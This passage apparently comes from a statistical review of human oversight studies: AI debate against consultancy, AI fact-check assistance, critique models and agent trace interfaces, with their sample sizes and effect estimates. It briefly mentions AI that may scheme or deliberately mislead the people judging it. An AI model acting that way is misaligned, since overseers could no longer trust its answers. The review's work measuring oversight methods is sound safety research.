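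Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, compared with 60.0% after consultancy. If the sessions were independent, the 95% interval on this gap would run from about 4 to 16 points, but they were not quite independent because each judge contributed several sessions.

A bigger problem is that the comparison was not randomised. All 68 judges did consultancy first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Initial accuracy was similar, at 63.2% in the debate sessions and 61.4% in the consultancy sessions. But careful people with several sessions of practice may get more out of any exchange with an AI, which could account for some of the ten points.

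### One debate result, several effect sizes

| Judges | Debate compared with | Accuracy | Gain | Independent judgements per condition to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | consultancy | 71.1% against 55.9% | 15.2 points | 154 |
| Mainstream | their own first answers | 71.1% against 64.2% | 6.9 points | 717 |
| Sceptical | consultancy | 69.0% against 64.3% | 4.7 points | 1,574 |
| Sceptical | their own first answers | 69.0% against 62.0% | 7.0 points | 720 |
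| All | consultancy | 70.1% against 60.0% | 10.1 points | 346 |
| All | their own first answers | 70.1% against 63.2% | 6.9 points | 729 |

Mainstream and sceptical judges gained almost exactly the same amount from debate relative to their own first answers, but mainstream judges appear to have gained three times as much when debate is compared with consultancy. This is because consultancy lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised that of sceptical judges from 59.3% to 64.3%. The drop accounts for about half of the 15.2-point gap between debate and consultancy for mainstream judges.

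Rahman and colleagues present debate's larger benefit for mainstream judges as a main finding, but the data do not establish it. In their statistical model, which allows for differences between participants, the test of whether debate's advantage depends on prior belief gives p = 0.13. Detecting a 10.5-point difference in that advantage between mainstream judges and sceptics would take about 640 judgements in each of the four groups, and the study had between 216 and 232. Debate's 4.7-point advantage among sceptics is not significant either (p = 0.2). More than half of it was there before any AI had argued, because sceptics happened to start 2.7 points higher in the debate sessions.

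The requirement of 717 treats first and final answers as if they came from separate groups of people. In fact each judge answered twice about the same claim, so a repeat could use the changes alone. A change counts as +1 if the judge moved from wrong to right, −1 if they moved from right to wrong, and 0 if they kept their answer. If c is the share of judgements that changed and d is the net gain, the variance of a change is c − d². Among mainstream judges in debate, 15.5% of judgements moved to the right answer and 8.6% moved away from it, so c is 0.241 and the requirement is

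n = 7.84 × (0.241 − 0.069²) / 0.069² = 389.0

or about 390 sessions in total, instead of 717 in each of two groups. The saving has a cost. Without a control group, a before-and-after study can't separate the effect of debate from the effect of thinking about a claim for another ten minutes.

### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Consultancy did badly with mainstream judges because they believed the AI. Rahman and colleagues' session counts imply that mainstream judges ended with the right answer in 86% of sessions where the consultant argued for it, but in only 29% where it argued against it. For sceptical judges, the figures were 82% and 47%. The sceptics resisted wrong advice more often, which put them ahead overall because the advice was wrong in about half the sessions.

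As with the human consultants in the reading experiments, the result depends on how often the consultant is right. If it is right in a share x of cases and mainstream judges keep behaving the same way, their accuracy is 0.286 + 0.575x. This equals 71.1%, the accuracy after debate, when x is 0.74, so debate's 15-point advantage would have disappeared with a consultant that was right three times out of four.

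Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, object that a judge who defers to a randomly assigned consultant scores badly by design, even though deferring to a real AI system that knows more than the judge is often sensible. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, add that consultancy is artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not otherwise give. Both teams used open consultancy, in which the AI chooses its own side, as Kenton and colleagues did in one of their tests. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that this can work even with an AI that may be scheming, if developers train it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible.

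Open consultancy is hard to improve on. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people questioned a version of GPT-4 that they knew was usually right, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, though it helped when the AI was wrong.

There is still a good case for random assignment. As Recchia and colleagues acknowledge, it gives a study equal power for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. If an AI errs 10% of the time, 100 judgements contain about ten errors, far too few to measure how well people catch them. Random assignment also matches the structure of debate, where one side is always wrong, so the comparison isolates what an opponent adds. Finally, a study with a usually honest adviser does not test for the risk of a system that deliberately misleads people.

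Much of this disagreement goes away if researchers assign sides at random but report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. Readers can then weight the two figures by the error rate they expect in practice, as in the calculation above. The weighting is only approximate, because people who know an adviser is usually right will trust it more than the judges in these experiments did.

### One judgement per person

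The second study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), collected 507 human judgements over five experiments. Each person judged only once, which avoids the problem of related judgements by the same person. The topics were ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image biological molecules. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of specific statements, each with one true and one false. No domain expert checked the statements.

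Participants first gave their general belief about the topic, for example whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This let the researchers balance people with true and false general beliefs. Participants then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. They chose again after a three-round debate or consultancy with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

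In a variant, participants read a debate about one pair of statements and then answered a question about a different pair on the same topic. This tested whether they had revised their general belief or only learned one fact. Two other groups read a debate, answered again, and then discussed the question with other people or with two AI models. Their second answers, given before the discussion, provide two more measurements of debate's effect.

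| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Moved to right answer | Moved to wrong answer | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 | 18 | 1.0 |
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 0.028 |
| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.56% | 58.43% | 18 | 11 | 1.0 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 | 0.118 |
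| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 | 1.0 |

Where people answered the same question twice, Carro and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only those who changed their answer. If debate had no effect on accuracy, changes to the right answer and changes away from it would be equally likely. In the main debate group, 23 people changed their answer, 19 of them to the right one. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time.

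The published p-value of 0.028 is higher than the uncorrected value because the researchers ran many tests and corrected for them with the Holm–Bonferroni method. This method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, capping each result at 1. The main result remains significant after this correction, which is a point in its favour.

The 16.3-point gain is probably higher than a repeat study would find. This group started at 41.3%, below chance, while the other two groups that answered the same question twice started at about 50% and 52% and gained 4 and 11 points. People who are unsure and unlucky the first time tend to do better on a second try, whatever they read in between. Of the 324 people in the three groups combined, 58 moved to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, a gain of 10.2 points with a 95% interval from about 5 to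 16. This pooled result is stronger evidence for debate than the 16.3-point result, although the estimated gain is smaller. A before-and-after study needs 66 people to detect a gain of 16.3 points and 186 to detect one of 10.2 points.

### A gain of eight points with a p-value of 1

In the related-question group, accuracy rose nearly eight points, from 50.56% to 58.43%, but the adjusted p-value was 1.0.

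Carro and colleagues tested whether final accuracy was above 50%, the rate for guessing, rather than the gain in accuracy, because the questions before and after the debate were different. Fifty-two of 89 people were right, about seven more than guessing would produce. A fair coin tossed 89 times gives a result at least that far from half about 14% of the time, so the result would not have been significant even if this had been the study's only test.

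The correction multiplies the p-value of 0.14 by eight, which takes it to the cap of 1. The value of 1.0 therefore does not prove that debate had no effect on related questions. The 95% interval for final accuracy, which accounts for people sharing a topic, runs from 49% to 67%. Even without the correction, the group would have needed about 275 people to have 80% power to distinguish a true accuracy of 58.4% from guessing.

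Carro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because final accuracy in the two versions of debate differed by only 0.8 points. The interval on that difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so the two versions would fail an equivalence test with any margin below about 13 points, and the benefit may carry over in full or not at all.

### Debate against consultancy

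For people who judged alone, Carro and colleagues report only one direct comparison between protocols, which is between the two versions of debate. They claim that debate helps and consultancy does not because the before-and-after test was significant for debate but not for consultancy. Two effects can easily produce these results without differing significantly from each other.

In the published counts, debate's estimated advantage over consultancy depends on the outcome used. Final accuracy was 57.6% after debate and 48.75% after consultancy, a gap of 8.9 points (interval about −6 to +24, p about 0.25). Accuracy changed by +16.3 points with debate and −2.5 points with consultancy, a gap of 18.8 points (interval about 2 to 36, p about 0.03 before any correction). Comparing changes adjusts for the debate group's lower starting accuracy, but if that accuracy was low partly by chance, some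 of the gain is a rebound rather than an effect of debate. The true effect is probably between the two estimates.

With 80 and 92 people, the minimum detectable effect on final accuracy is about 20 points. The researchers had planned for at least 200 people, 20 for each combination of protocol and prior belief, based on a conventional "medium" effect. Reliably detecting the 8.9-point gap would take nearly 500 people per condition.

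The two groups also differed in pay, which averaged £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. The researchers recruited roughly 690 people across the study and kept 507. They dropped those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly and, where needed, randomly removed others to balance the beliefs. None of this shows that the comparison is wrong, but it adds uncertainty that the intervals leave out.

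The effect on confidence was much clearer than the effect on accuracy. After consultancy, people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale (p < 0.001), although their accuracy did not improve. After debate, it rose from 58 to 68. A study too small to detect a change in accuracy may therefore still detect a rise in overconfidence.

### Replacing people with AI judges

Samples of 500 people are expensive even when each judgement takes only ten minutes. Using AI judges would remove this limit on sample size. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 decisions by AI judges on the same material, but the results did not match those from human judges.

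When given no instructions about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before a debate and 78.9% after it. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, and three other commercial models showed no significant change. Three small open models became less accurate, but the drop was significant only for Google's Gemma, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second.

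The researchers also told models to hold a true or false general belief, to mimic the human groups. People who began with a false general belief went from 20% to 44% on the specific question after a debate. With the same kind of false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8%, GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. Of these three models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro would have correctly predicted the direction of the human result.

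Carro and colleagues suggest that the commercial models already had most of the facts, so debate could add little. A model instructed to hold a false belief may also have been following the instruction more than responding to the evidence.

The COVID-19 experiment is more encouraging in some respects. GPT-4o judged debates correctly 69.8% of the time, compared with 70.1% for humans, and debate beat consultancy with every kind of AI judge that Rahman and colleagues tried. But GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the human judge in only 67.9% of debates. Two judges with these accuracies would agree about 58% of the time if their errors were independent. When the researchers gave the AI judges the demographics and beliefs of the real participants, agreement was 66.1%, and accuracy rose to between 77% and 79%, well above that of the people they were imitating. The size of debate's advantage also differed.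 With a small Qwen model as the judge, debate led consultancy by 19 points, nearly twice its lead with human judges.

More decisions from the AI judge narrow the interval around debate's effect on that judge, but they don't reduce the difference between that effect and debate's effect on people. The 75,000 decisions also cover only 100 pairs of statements, so they provide little evidence about how debate would do on other questions.

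Debate can help weak AI judges under some conditions. Elasky and colleagues tested it on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, so nobody had to defend an assigned falsehood. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages separate scores for correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by always approving.

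Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, though one of those gains fell to about 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The other two pairings changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points. Elasky and colleagues calculate that these two comparisons could have detected gains of about 3 and 5 points, so the lack of a significant result is informative here, unlike in most human studies.

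In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. These differences may explain the results. The explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings, but it fits the failures that Carro and colleagues found, where most of the judges already knew the answers.

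Elasky and colleagues also tested a weaker and a stronger AI judge on the same programming transcripts. With the stronger judge, the score after debate hardly changed, from 0.833 to 0.837, while the score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805. Debate's lead therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Based on the published intervals, detecting the first lead takes about 135 problems and the second about 1,140. Researchers can therefore use an AI judge in place of people to plan a study only if it is about as good as they are when neither has help, and checking this requires human judgements on the same material.

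## AI assistance for people checking facts

In the debate experiments, an AI argued for an answer. Researchers have also tested simpler kinds of help, such as search results or a suggested verdict, on factual questions with larger groups of people. When the judges could also look things up themselves, the average gain in accuracy was at most 6 points.

### Sentences with an uncertain AI verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's output help people most. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the team treated the majority label as correct.

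The fact-checker was a Gemini model that the researchers trained on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations as evidence, explained what the evidence implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

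The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while unassisted raters recruited through Prolific were right 75.1% of the time. A human check therefore adds little on most sentences, but it helped on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human vote for these sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall, significantly better than the AI alone (p = .012). The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on the same data, so the improvement may be smaller on new sentences.

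These 280 sentences were the main test of assistance. It was a hard test, because the assistant was less accurate than the people it was supposed to help.

One group of raters had no help. Eight other groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, such as the search results alone, the search results with the selected quotations, or the verdict with or without an explanation and a confidence score. The last group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, which amounts to a one-turn debate. All raters could do their own research online, and each took part in only one group.

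Unassisted raters were right 67.3% of the time. Search results with selected evidence raised this to 73.3% (p = .023). Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the debate, neither significantly different from no help. The other six groups did slightly better than the unassisted one, but not significantly.

The gain from evidence is probably 6 points. One figure caption puts unassisted accuracy at 69.3%, which would reduce the gain to 4 points, but the text repeatedly gives a lower baseline, and only that baseline fits the separate accuracies for right and wrong AI verdicts.

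### Two large effects inside a small average

Most of the help seemed to do nothing, but this was not because raters ignored it. Jain and colleagues also split the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right:

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
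| Full output with verdict, no confidence score | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure follows from the other two in its row. With the full output, raters gained 14.7 points when the verdict was right and lost about 16.5 when it was wrong. If a is the share of right verdicts, h the gain when the verdict is right and m the loss when it is wrong, the average effect is

a × h − (1 − a) × m = 0.605 × 14.7 − 0.395 × 16.5 = 2.4 points

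which agrees with the observed difference of 2.5 apart from rounding.

Detecting the 14.7-point gain takes 118 independent ratings per group, and detecting the 16.5-point loss takes 140. Because the two largely cancel, the average effect is only 2.5 points, and detecting it takes 5,405 ratings per group. Researchers who report only overall accuracy could therefore collect thousands of ratings and still conclude that the full output makes no difference, even though it strongly affects how people judge.

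The average also depends on how often the assistant is right. With these two effects, the full output helps overall if more than 53% of its verdicts are right and does harm otherwise. On the complete set of sentences, where the fact-checker was right far more often, assisted raters beat unassisted ones in a later round but did not beat the fact-checker.

Separating the two effects requires enough ratings of wrong verdicts. A study needs 140 of them, which takes about 355 ratings in total if 39.5% of verdicts are wrong, or about 1,140 if 12.3% are wrong, as on the complete set.

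Showing evidence without a verdict appears to avoid the trade-off. It raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right (p = .009) and by a non-significant 2.5 points when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues consider this the ideal form of help because it does no harm when the AI errs. However, the 95% interval for the 2.5-point gain runs from roughly −6 to +10, so a moderate loss is still possible. The difference from the full output is much better supported, since a loss of 16.5 points lies well outside that interval.

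### The ratings behind a gain of four or six points

Suppose every rating is independent. To detect the smaller of the two possible gains, from 69.3% to 73.3%, each group needs

7.84 × (0.693 × 0.307 + 0.733 × 0.267) / 0.04² = 2,001.5

or about 2,000 ratings. A gain of 6 points from 67.3% takes 906.

Each group in the study had about 72 raters, who together spent about 185 hours rating at about 14 ratings an hour. Each group's roughly 2,600 ratings covered 611 sentences, because the researchers included sentences with AI confidence up to 75%. If the ratings were spread evenly, about 1,190 of them fell on the 280 sentences, or 16 to 17 per rater.

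The researchers allowed for differences between raters with a mixed-effects logistic model. It measures effects in log-odds, where an accuracy p becomes the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The effect of evidence was 0.308, with a standard error of 0.136. With n independent ratings per group, the square of that standard error would be

1/(n × 0.673 × 0.327) + 1/(n × 0.733 × 0.267) = 9.65/n

This equals 0.136² when n is 522. The 1,190 ratings therefore carried about as much information as 522 independent ones, which is a design effect of 2.3. A correlation of 0.08 between ratings by the same person is enough to produce that effect.

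With the same design effect, detecting 4 points takes about 4,600 ratings from nearly 280 raters in each group, and detecting 6 points takes about 2,100 ratings from 125 raters in each group. With 72 raters per group, the minimum detectable effect was about 8 points. Raters took longer on each sentence with every form of AI assistance, so a fixed number of hours yields fewer assisted ratings.

Using the same sentences in every group can reduce the number of ratings needed. A difficult sentence lowers accuracy with and without help, so its difficulty largely cancels out when one group's accuracy is subtracted from the other's. If two ratings of the same sentence had a correlation of 0.3 and help worked equally well on every sentence, the number needed would fall by 30%, from 2,002 independent ratings to 1,401. The model that gave p = .023 has no term for sentences, so that analysis does not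 benefit from this reduction.

However, help doesn't work equally well on every sentence. This variation matters little for a conclusion about these 280 sentences, but it counts as noise in a conclusion about new ones. If the effect of evidence had a standard deviation of 30 points across sentences, a sample of 280 would contribute 30/√280, or 1.8 points, to the standard error. That would be a considerable addition to the model's standard error of about 2.8 points. Using more sentences would reduce this contribution, but using more raters would not.

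### One significant result among nine

Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with the same unassisted group, and one comparison was significant. Before the experiment, they did not predict that evidence would work best, and they thought assistance could help, do harm or make no difference.

If the nine comparisons were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value of .023 or lower would be 1 − 0.977⁹, or 19%. The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Carro and colleagues applied to their debate results, raises the p-value for the gain from evidence to .21, which is not significant.

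All nine assisted groups were also compared with the same 72 unassisted people. If those people happened to be weaker or less careful than usual, every form of help would look better than it was. Eight of the nine assisted groups scored above the unassisted group, which could reflect chance differences in the unassisted group as easily as a small benefit from almost any help.

Evidence also scored higher than debate in a direct comparison (p = .003), but this comparison of the highest and lowest scores was chosen after the results were in. The best independent support comes from the reading experiments, where human judges in one study and an AI judge in another did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. Those results make it plausible that evidence is the useful part of an AI's output, but they don't confirm the 6-point estimate, which is probably too high given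 that it only just reaches significance in a study of this size.

### Whether the gain faded

The researchers tested the same evidence twice more. In one test, new raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. For the other, a later round covering all 1,918 sentences, the researchers invited everyone who had taken part before. Many of these raters had practised on the earlier rounds or on other fact-checking projects.

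| Round | Unassisted | With evidence | Gain | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 67.3% | 73.3% | 6.0 points | +1 to +11 |
| With bonus pay | 68.9% | 72.4% | 3.5 points | −2 to +9 |
| Later | 74.1% | about 75.5% | about 1.4 points | −3 to +6 |

The last row is partly a reconstruction. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with individual human ratings of the 280 sentences gave 89.9% accuracy with evidence and 89.7% without. The AI's verdicts are the same in both cases, so the 0.2-point difference comes entirely from the 280 sentences, where it is between one and two percentage points.

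Jain and colleagues conclude that evidence stops helping as raters improve. They support this with a test on a slightly larger set of sentences, those with AI confidence up to 70%, where evidence made no significant difference (p = .647). But the estimated effect was 0.084 in log-odds with a standard error of 0.183, so the 95% interval runs from −0.28 to +0.44 and includes the first round's estimate of 0.308. The two results are consistent, since a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p about .33).

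Both explanations have some support. Practice did improve the raters, whose unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences rose by almost 7 points, so they may have been finding for themselves what the evidence used to supply. But the gain from the evidence was already smaller in the bonus round, whose raters had no extra practice. That is consistent with luck having inflated the first estimate, although the bonus might also have made people research more carefully on their own.

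Both probably played a part. Weighting the three estimates by their precision gives a gain of about 3 points, with an interval from roughly 0 to 6. Detecting a 3-point gain over a baseline of 70% takes about 3,550 independent ratings per group. Testing whether the gain really fell from 6.0 to 1.4 points takes about 2,900 ratings in each of four groups.

In the same later round, the full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004). The p-value is probably slightly too low because the statistical model adjusts for differences between sentences but not between raters. Accuracy fell because the assistant was still right only 60.5% of the time, and following it hurts people more as their own accuracy improves.

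### Twenty minutes of research per question

Fourteen ratings an hour leaves about four minutes for each sentence. In the main experiment of their study of confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues gave people about 20 minutes to research each question online. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Before researching a question, everyone saw GPT-4's answer to it. They knew that these answers were usually right, and 75% of them were. Half of the participants also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

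The 5,088 judgements took about 1,700 hours of research and cost roughly $89,000 before bonuses. The researchers planned for a 90% chance of detecting a gain of about 8 points.

People with the guidance were right 73% of the time and people without it 74% (p = .19). This null result is much more informative than most. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 6 points in one group and 4 in the other, so with about 53 people in each, the standard error of the difference is

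√(0.06²/53 + 0.04²/53) = 0.0099

or 1 point. The 95% interval runs from about −3 to +1, which excludes any gain worth having from this guidance on these questions. The minimum detectable effect was a little under 3 points, far better than the plan required.

The plan implies an expected standard deviation of about 13 points. A separate group of ten people who answered the questions without AI help had a standard deviation of 12. Seeing the same AI answer probably made the main participants' scores more alike, because people who follow the same advice make the same mistakes. Their average accuracy was also nearly the same as the AI's. The ten unassisted people also averaged 73%, but their scores included 50%, 58%, 88% and 90%. The top two were higher than the scores of all 106 people in the main experiment.

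The precision applies only to these 48 questions. In the researchers' model, questions varied about three times as much as people did, so a new set of questions could shift the result more than new participants would.

The guidance did not make people better at catching errors. When GPT-4 was wrong, both groups moved towards its answer by the same amount, and many people became more confident in that answer after 20 minutes of research. When GPT-4 was right, people with guidance moved towards its answer less than people without guidance. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested research questions were likely to be useful, so better guidance might have helped.

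The harm was significant among the 67 people in the first wave (p = .027) but absent among the 39 in the second, who earned $15 extra for each correct answer. The difference between the waves is not clearly significant (p roughly .07), and the instructions had also changed, so the bonus may not explain it.

The null result from the smaller experiment by Recchia and colleagues is much less informative. Half of the 192 participants read arguments for both answers, and each person answered four questions. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest, but with 384 judgements per group, the interval on the difference runs from about −2 to +10 points. The observed 4-point gain is as large as the smaller estimate for evidence in the DeepMind study. This null result is compatible with a gain of that size, whereas the other null result rules it out.

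### Critiques that other people prefer

A year earlier, OpenAI had tested AI help on a slower task. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code that contained known bugs and wrote critiques, which took about 50 minutes each. In the assisted condition, the form already contained CriticGPT's comments, which the contractor could keep, edit or delete.

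Other contractors then compared critiques without knowing who had written them, and preferred the assisted critique to the unassisted one 60.4% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) described this as people with help outperforming people without it 60% of the time.

The published interval of 58.0% to 62.8% is a 69% interval, about one standard error either way. The usual 95% interval runs from about 56% to 65%. This still excludes 50%, so the preference is statistically significant. About 180 independent comparisons are enough to detect a preference of this size. At two critiques per comparison and 50 minutes per critique, that takes about 300 hours of reviewing.

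The 60% preference comes from comparing two critiques of the same code. It does not measure how often a reviewer reaches the right verdict, so it is not equivalent to a 10-point gain in accuracy. Assisted critiques were more complete than critiques by people alone, but they also contained more trivial or invented problems. A study of accuracy would have to test whether the extra real problems outweigh the false ones.

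McAleese and colleagues also measured accuracy directly. They showed contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and gave them 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. CriticGPT's comments made only a small, non-significant difference. The researchers suspect the critic was too weak for these problems, because they had sampled many solutions to find a correct one but gave the critic a single attempt. CriticGPT was built on GPT-4, so neither result shows what current critics can do. But the same kind of assistant had a clear benefit on only one of the two outcomes, so a planner can't assume that an effect on preferences will also appear in verdicts.

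### What size of gain to expect

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measures each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

People with AI help did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). If the AI was better than the people, much of their improvement could have come from following it, and they would have done even better by always following it.

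Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI help, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. Help improved people's accuracy more in the first task, but only in the second were people with help more accurate than the AI alone.

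Detecting an effect of size g with 80% power requires about 15.7/g² people per group, so an average effect of 0.64 requires only 39. That is too few for an oversight experiment, because oversight matters most where nobody can simply trust the AI's verdict. The closest match to that situation in the meta-analysis is the experiments in which people were better than the AI. In those experiments, AI help raised performance above what people achieved alone by g = 0.46 (interval 0.28 to 0.66), which takes about 75 people per group to detect.

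The 280 sentences are an example of this. Raters' scores on them had a standard deviation of about 17 points, partly because raters differed in skill and partly because each rated so few sentences. With that spread, a g of 0.46 is about 8 points, and the first round's 6-point gain is a g of about 0.35. The pooled gain of 3 points is under 0.2, below the range for the average experiment. The conversion is rough because the same gain in points produces a larger g when each person makes more judgements and the scores vary less.

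The average is also a poor guide to any single experiment, because almost all the variation between effects reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error (94% for the comparison with people alone). Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average. That fits the DeepMind results, in which adding them to a verdict made raters trust it more whether or not it was right.

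People may do better once they know when the AI is reliable. In an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to an AI beat both the AI alone and unassisted people on general-knowledge questions. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that people were right more often when they talked to the AI less. They suggest that participants answered what they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. This strategy works well when people know answers that the AI gets wrong, but it doesn't involve checking the AI's reasoning, and its advantage shrinks as the AI becomes more accurate.

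Learning when to trust an AI also takes feedback, which most experiments leave out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no correct answers shown afterwards. People who received explanations without feedback did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31). People who received both explanations and feedback tended to do better than that baseline (g = 0.30), although the interval for this estimate includes zero.

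The published procedure for the DeepMind study describes no feedback on individual ratings, so its practised raters are not a test of this idea. None of the 74 papers randomly assigned feedback, so the pattern may come from other differences between the experiments. Berger and colleagues estimate the overall advantage of feedback at g = 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. A randomised experiment would need about 136 people per group to detect an advantage of that size.

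## Twelve people reviewing the traces of a web agent

Unlike fact checkers, who judge one sentence or answer at a time, people who check an AI agent also have to work out how it reached its answer, which may depend on a page it never opened or a price it guessed. Many agents therefore display a trace, a record of their steps with reasoning, actions and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display of the trace helps people spot wrong answers. Accuracy was about four points higher with the new display, but the study was far too small to tell whether the display was the reason.

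### The experiment

Twelve employees of a large technology firm, all with some experience with agents, each reviewed eight answers from a web agent. They said whether each answer was correct, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and explained their decision. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran in Magentic-UI, a system in which an AI browses the web for a user. The questions came from AssistantBench, a collection of time-consuming web research tasks. One question was how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to a children's museum.

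The researchers split the questions into two sets of four, each with two correct and two incorrect answers. Every participant judged one set with the ordinary trace and the other with the new interface. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the interfaces and which set went with each, so that practice or an easier set would not favour either interface. Each answer had a five-minute time limit, but participants could continue after the timer ran out and turned red. They could use the web freely throughout.

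The new interface kept the full trace and added two lists. One showed the requirements for a correct answer, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. The other showed the agent's assumptions. Clicking an entry brought up the relevant text and screenshots. The researchers wrote the lists by hand and followed the trace even where it was wrong, so a requirement that the agent falsely reported as met still got a green tick.

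| Outcome | Judgements per interface | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48 | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all answers | 48 | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time, wrong answers caught | 13 | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all answers | 48 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence, wrong answers accepted | 11 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

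Participants were right in 35 of 48 judgements with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new interface. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, but rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. The whole gain therefore comes from avoiding two false alarms.

### What a Hedges' g of 0.18 means

Hedges' g, the measure in the meta-analysis of human–AI experiments, lets researchers compare results measured in different units. Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau (2018), in *A review of effect sizes and their confidence intervals, Part I*, set out the calculation. It starts from Cohen's d, the difference between the averages M1 and M2 divided by the standard deviation S of the scores:

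d = (M2 − M1) / S

In small samples d is too large on average, and Hedges' correction shrinks it:

g = d × [1 − 3/(4ν − 1)]

Here ν is the number of scores minus two. Twelve people with one score per interface give 24 scores, so ν is 22 and the correction multiplies d by 0.966.

A participant's score is the share of four judgements they got right. If a gain of 4.2 points corresponds to a g of 0.18, the standard deviation of these scores is about 23 points. The interval for g, from −0.52 to 0.94, is then roughly −12 to +22 points.

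Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues follow a common convention in which a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels suit accuracy poorly, because g depends on how many judgements go into each score. The same gain in accuracy is a g of only 0.1 when each score is a single judgement. Percentage points are easier to interpret here.

### What 48 judgements can detect
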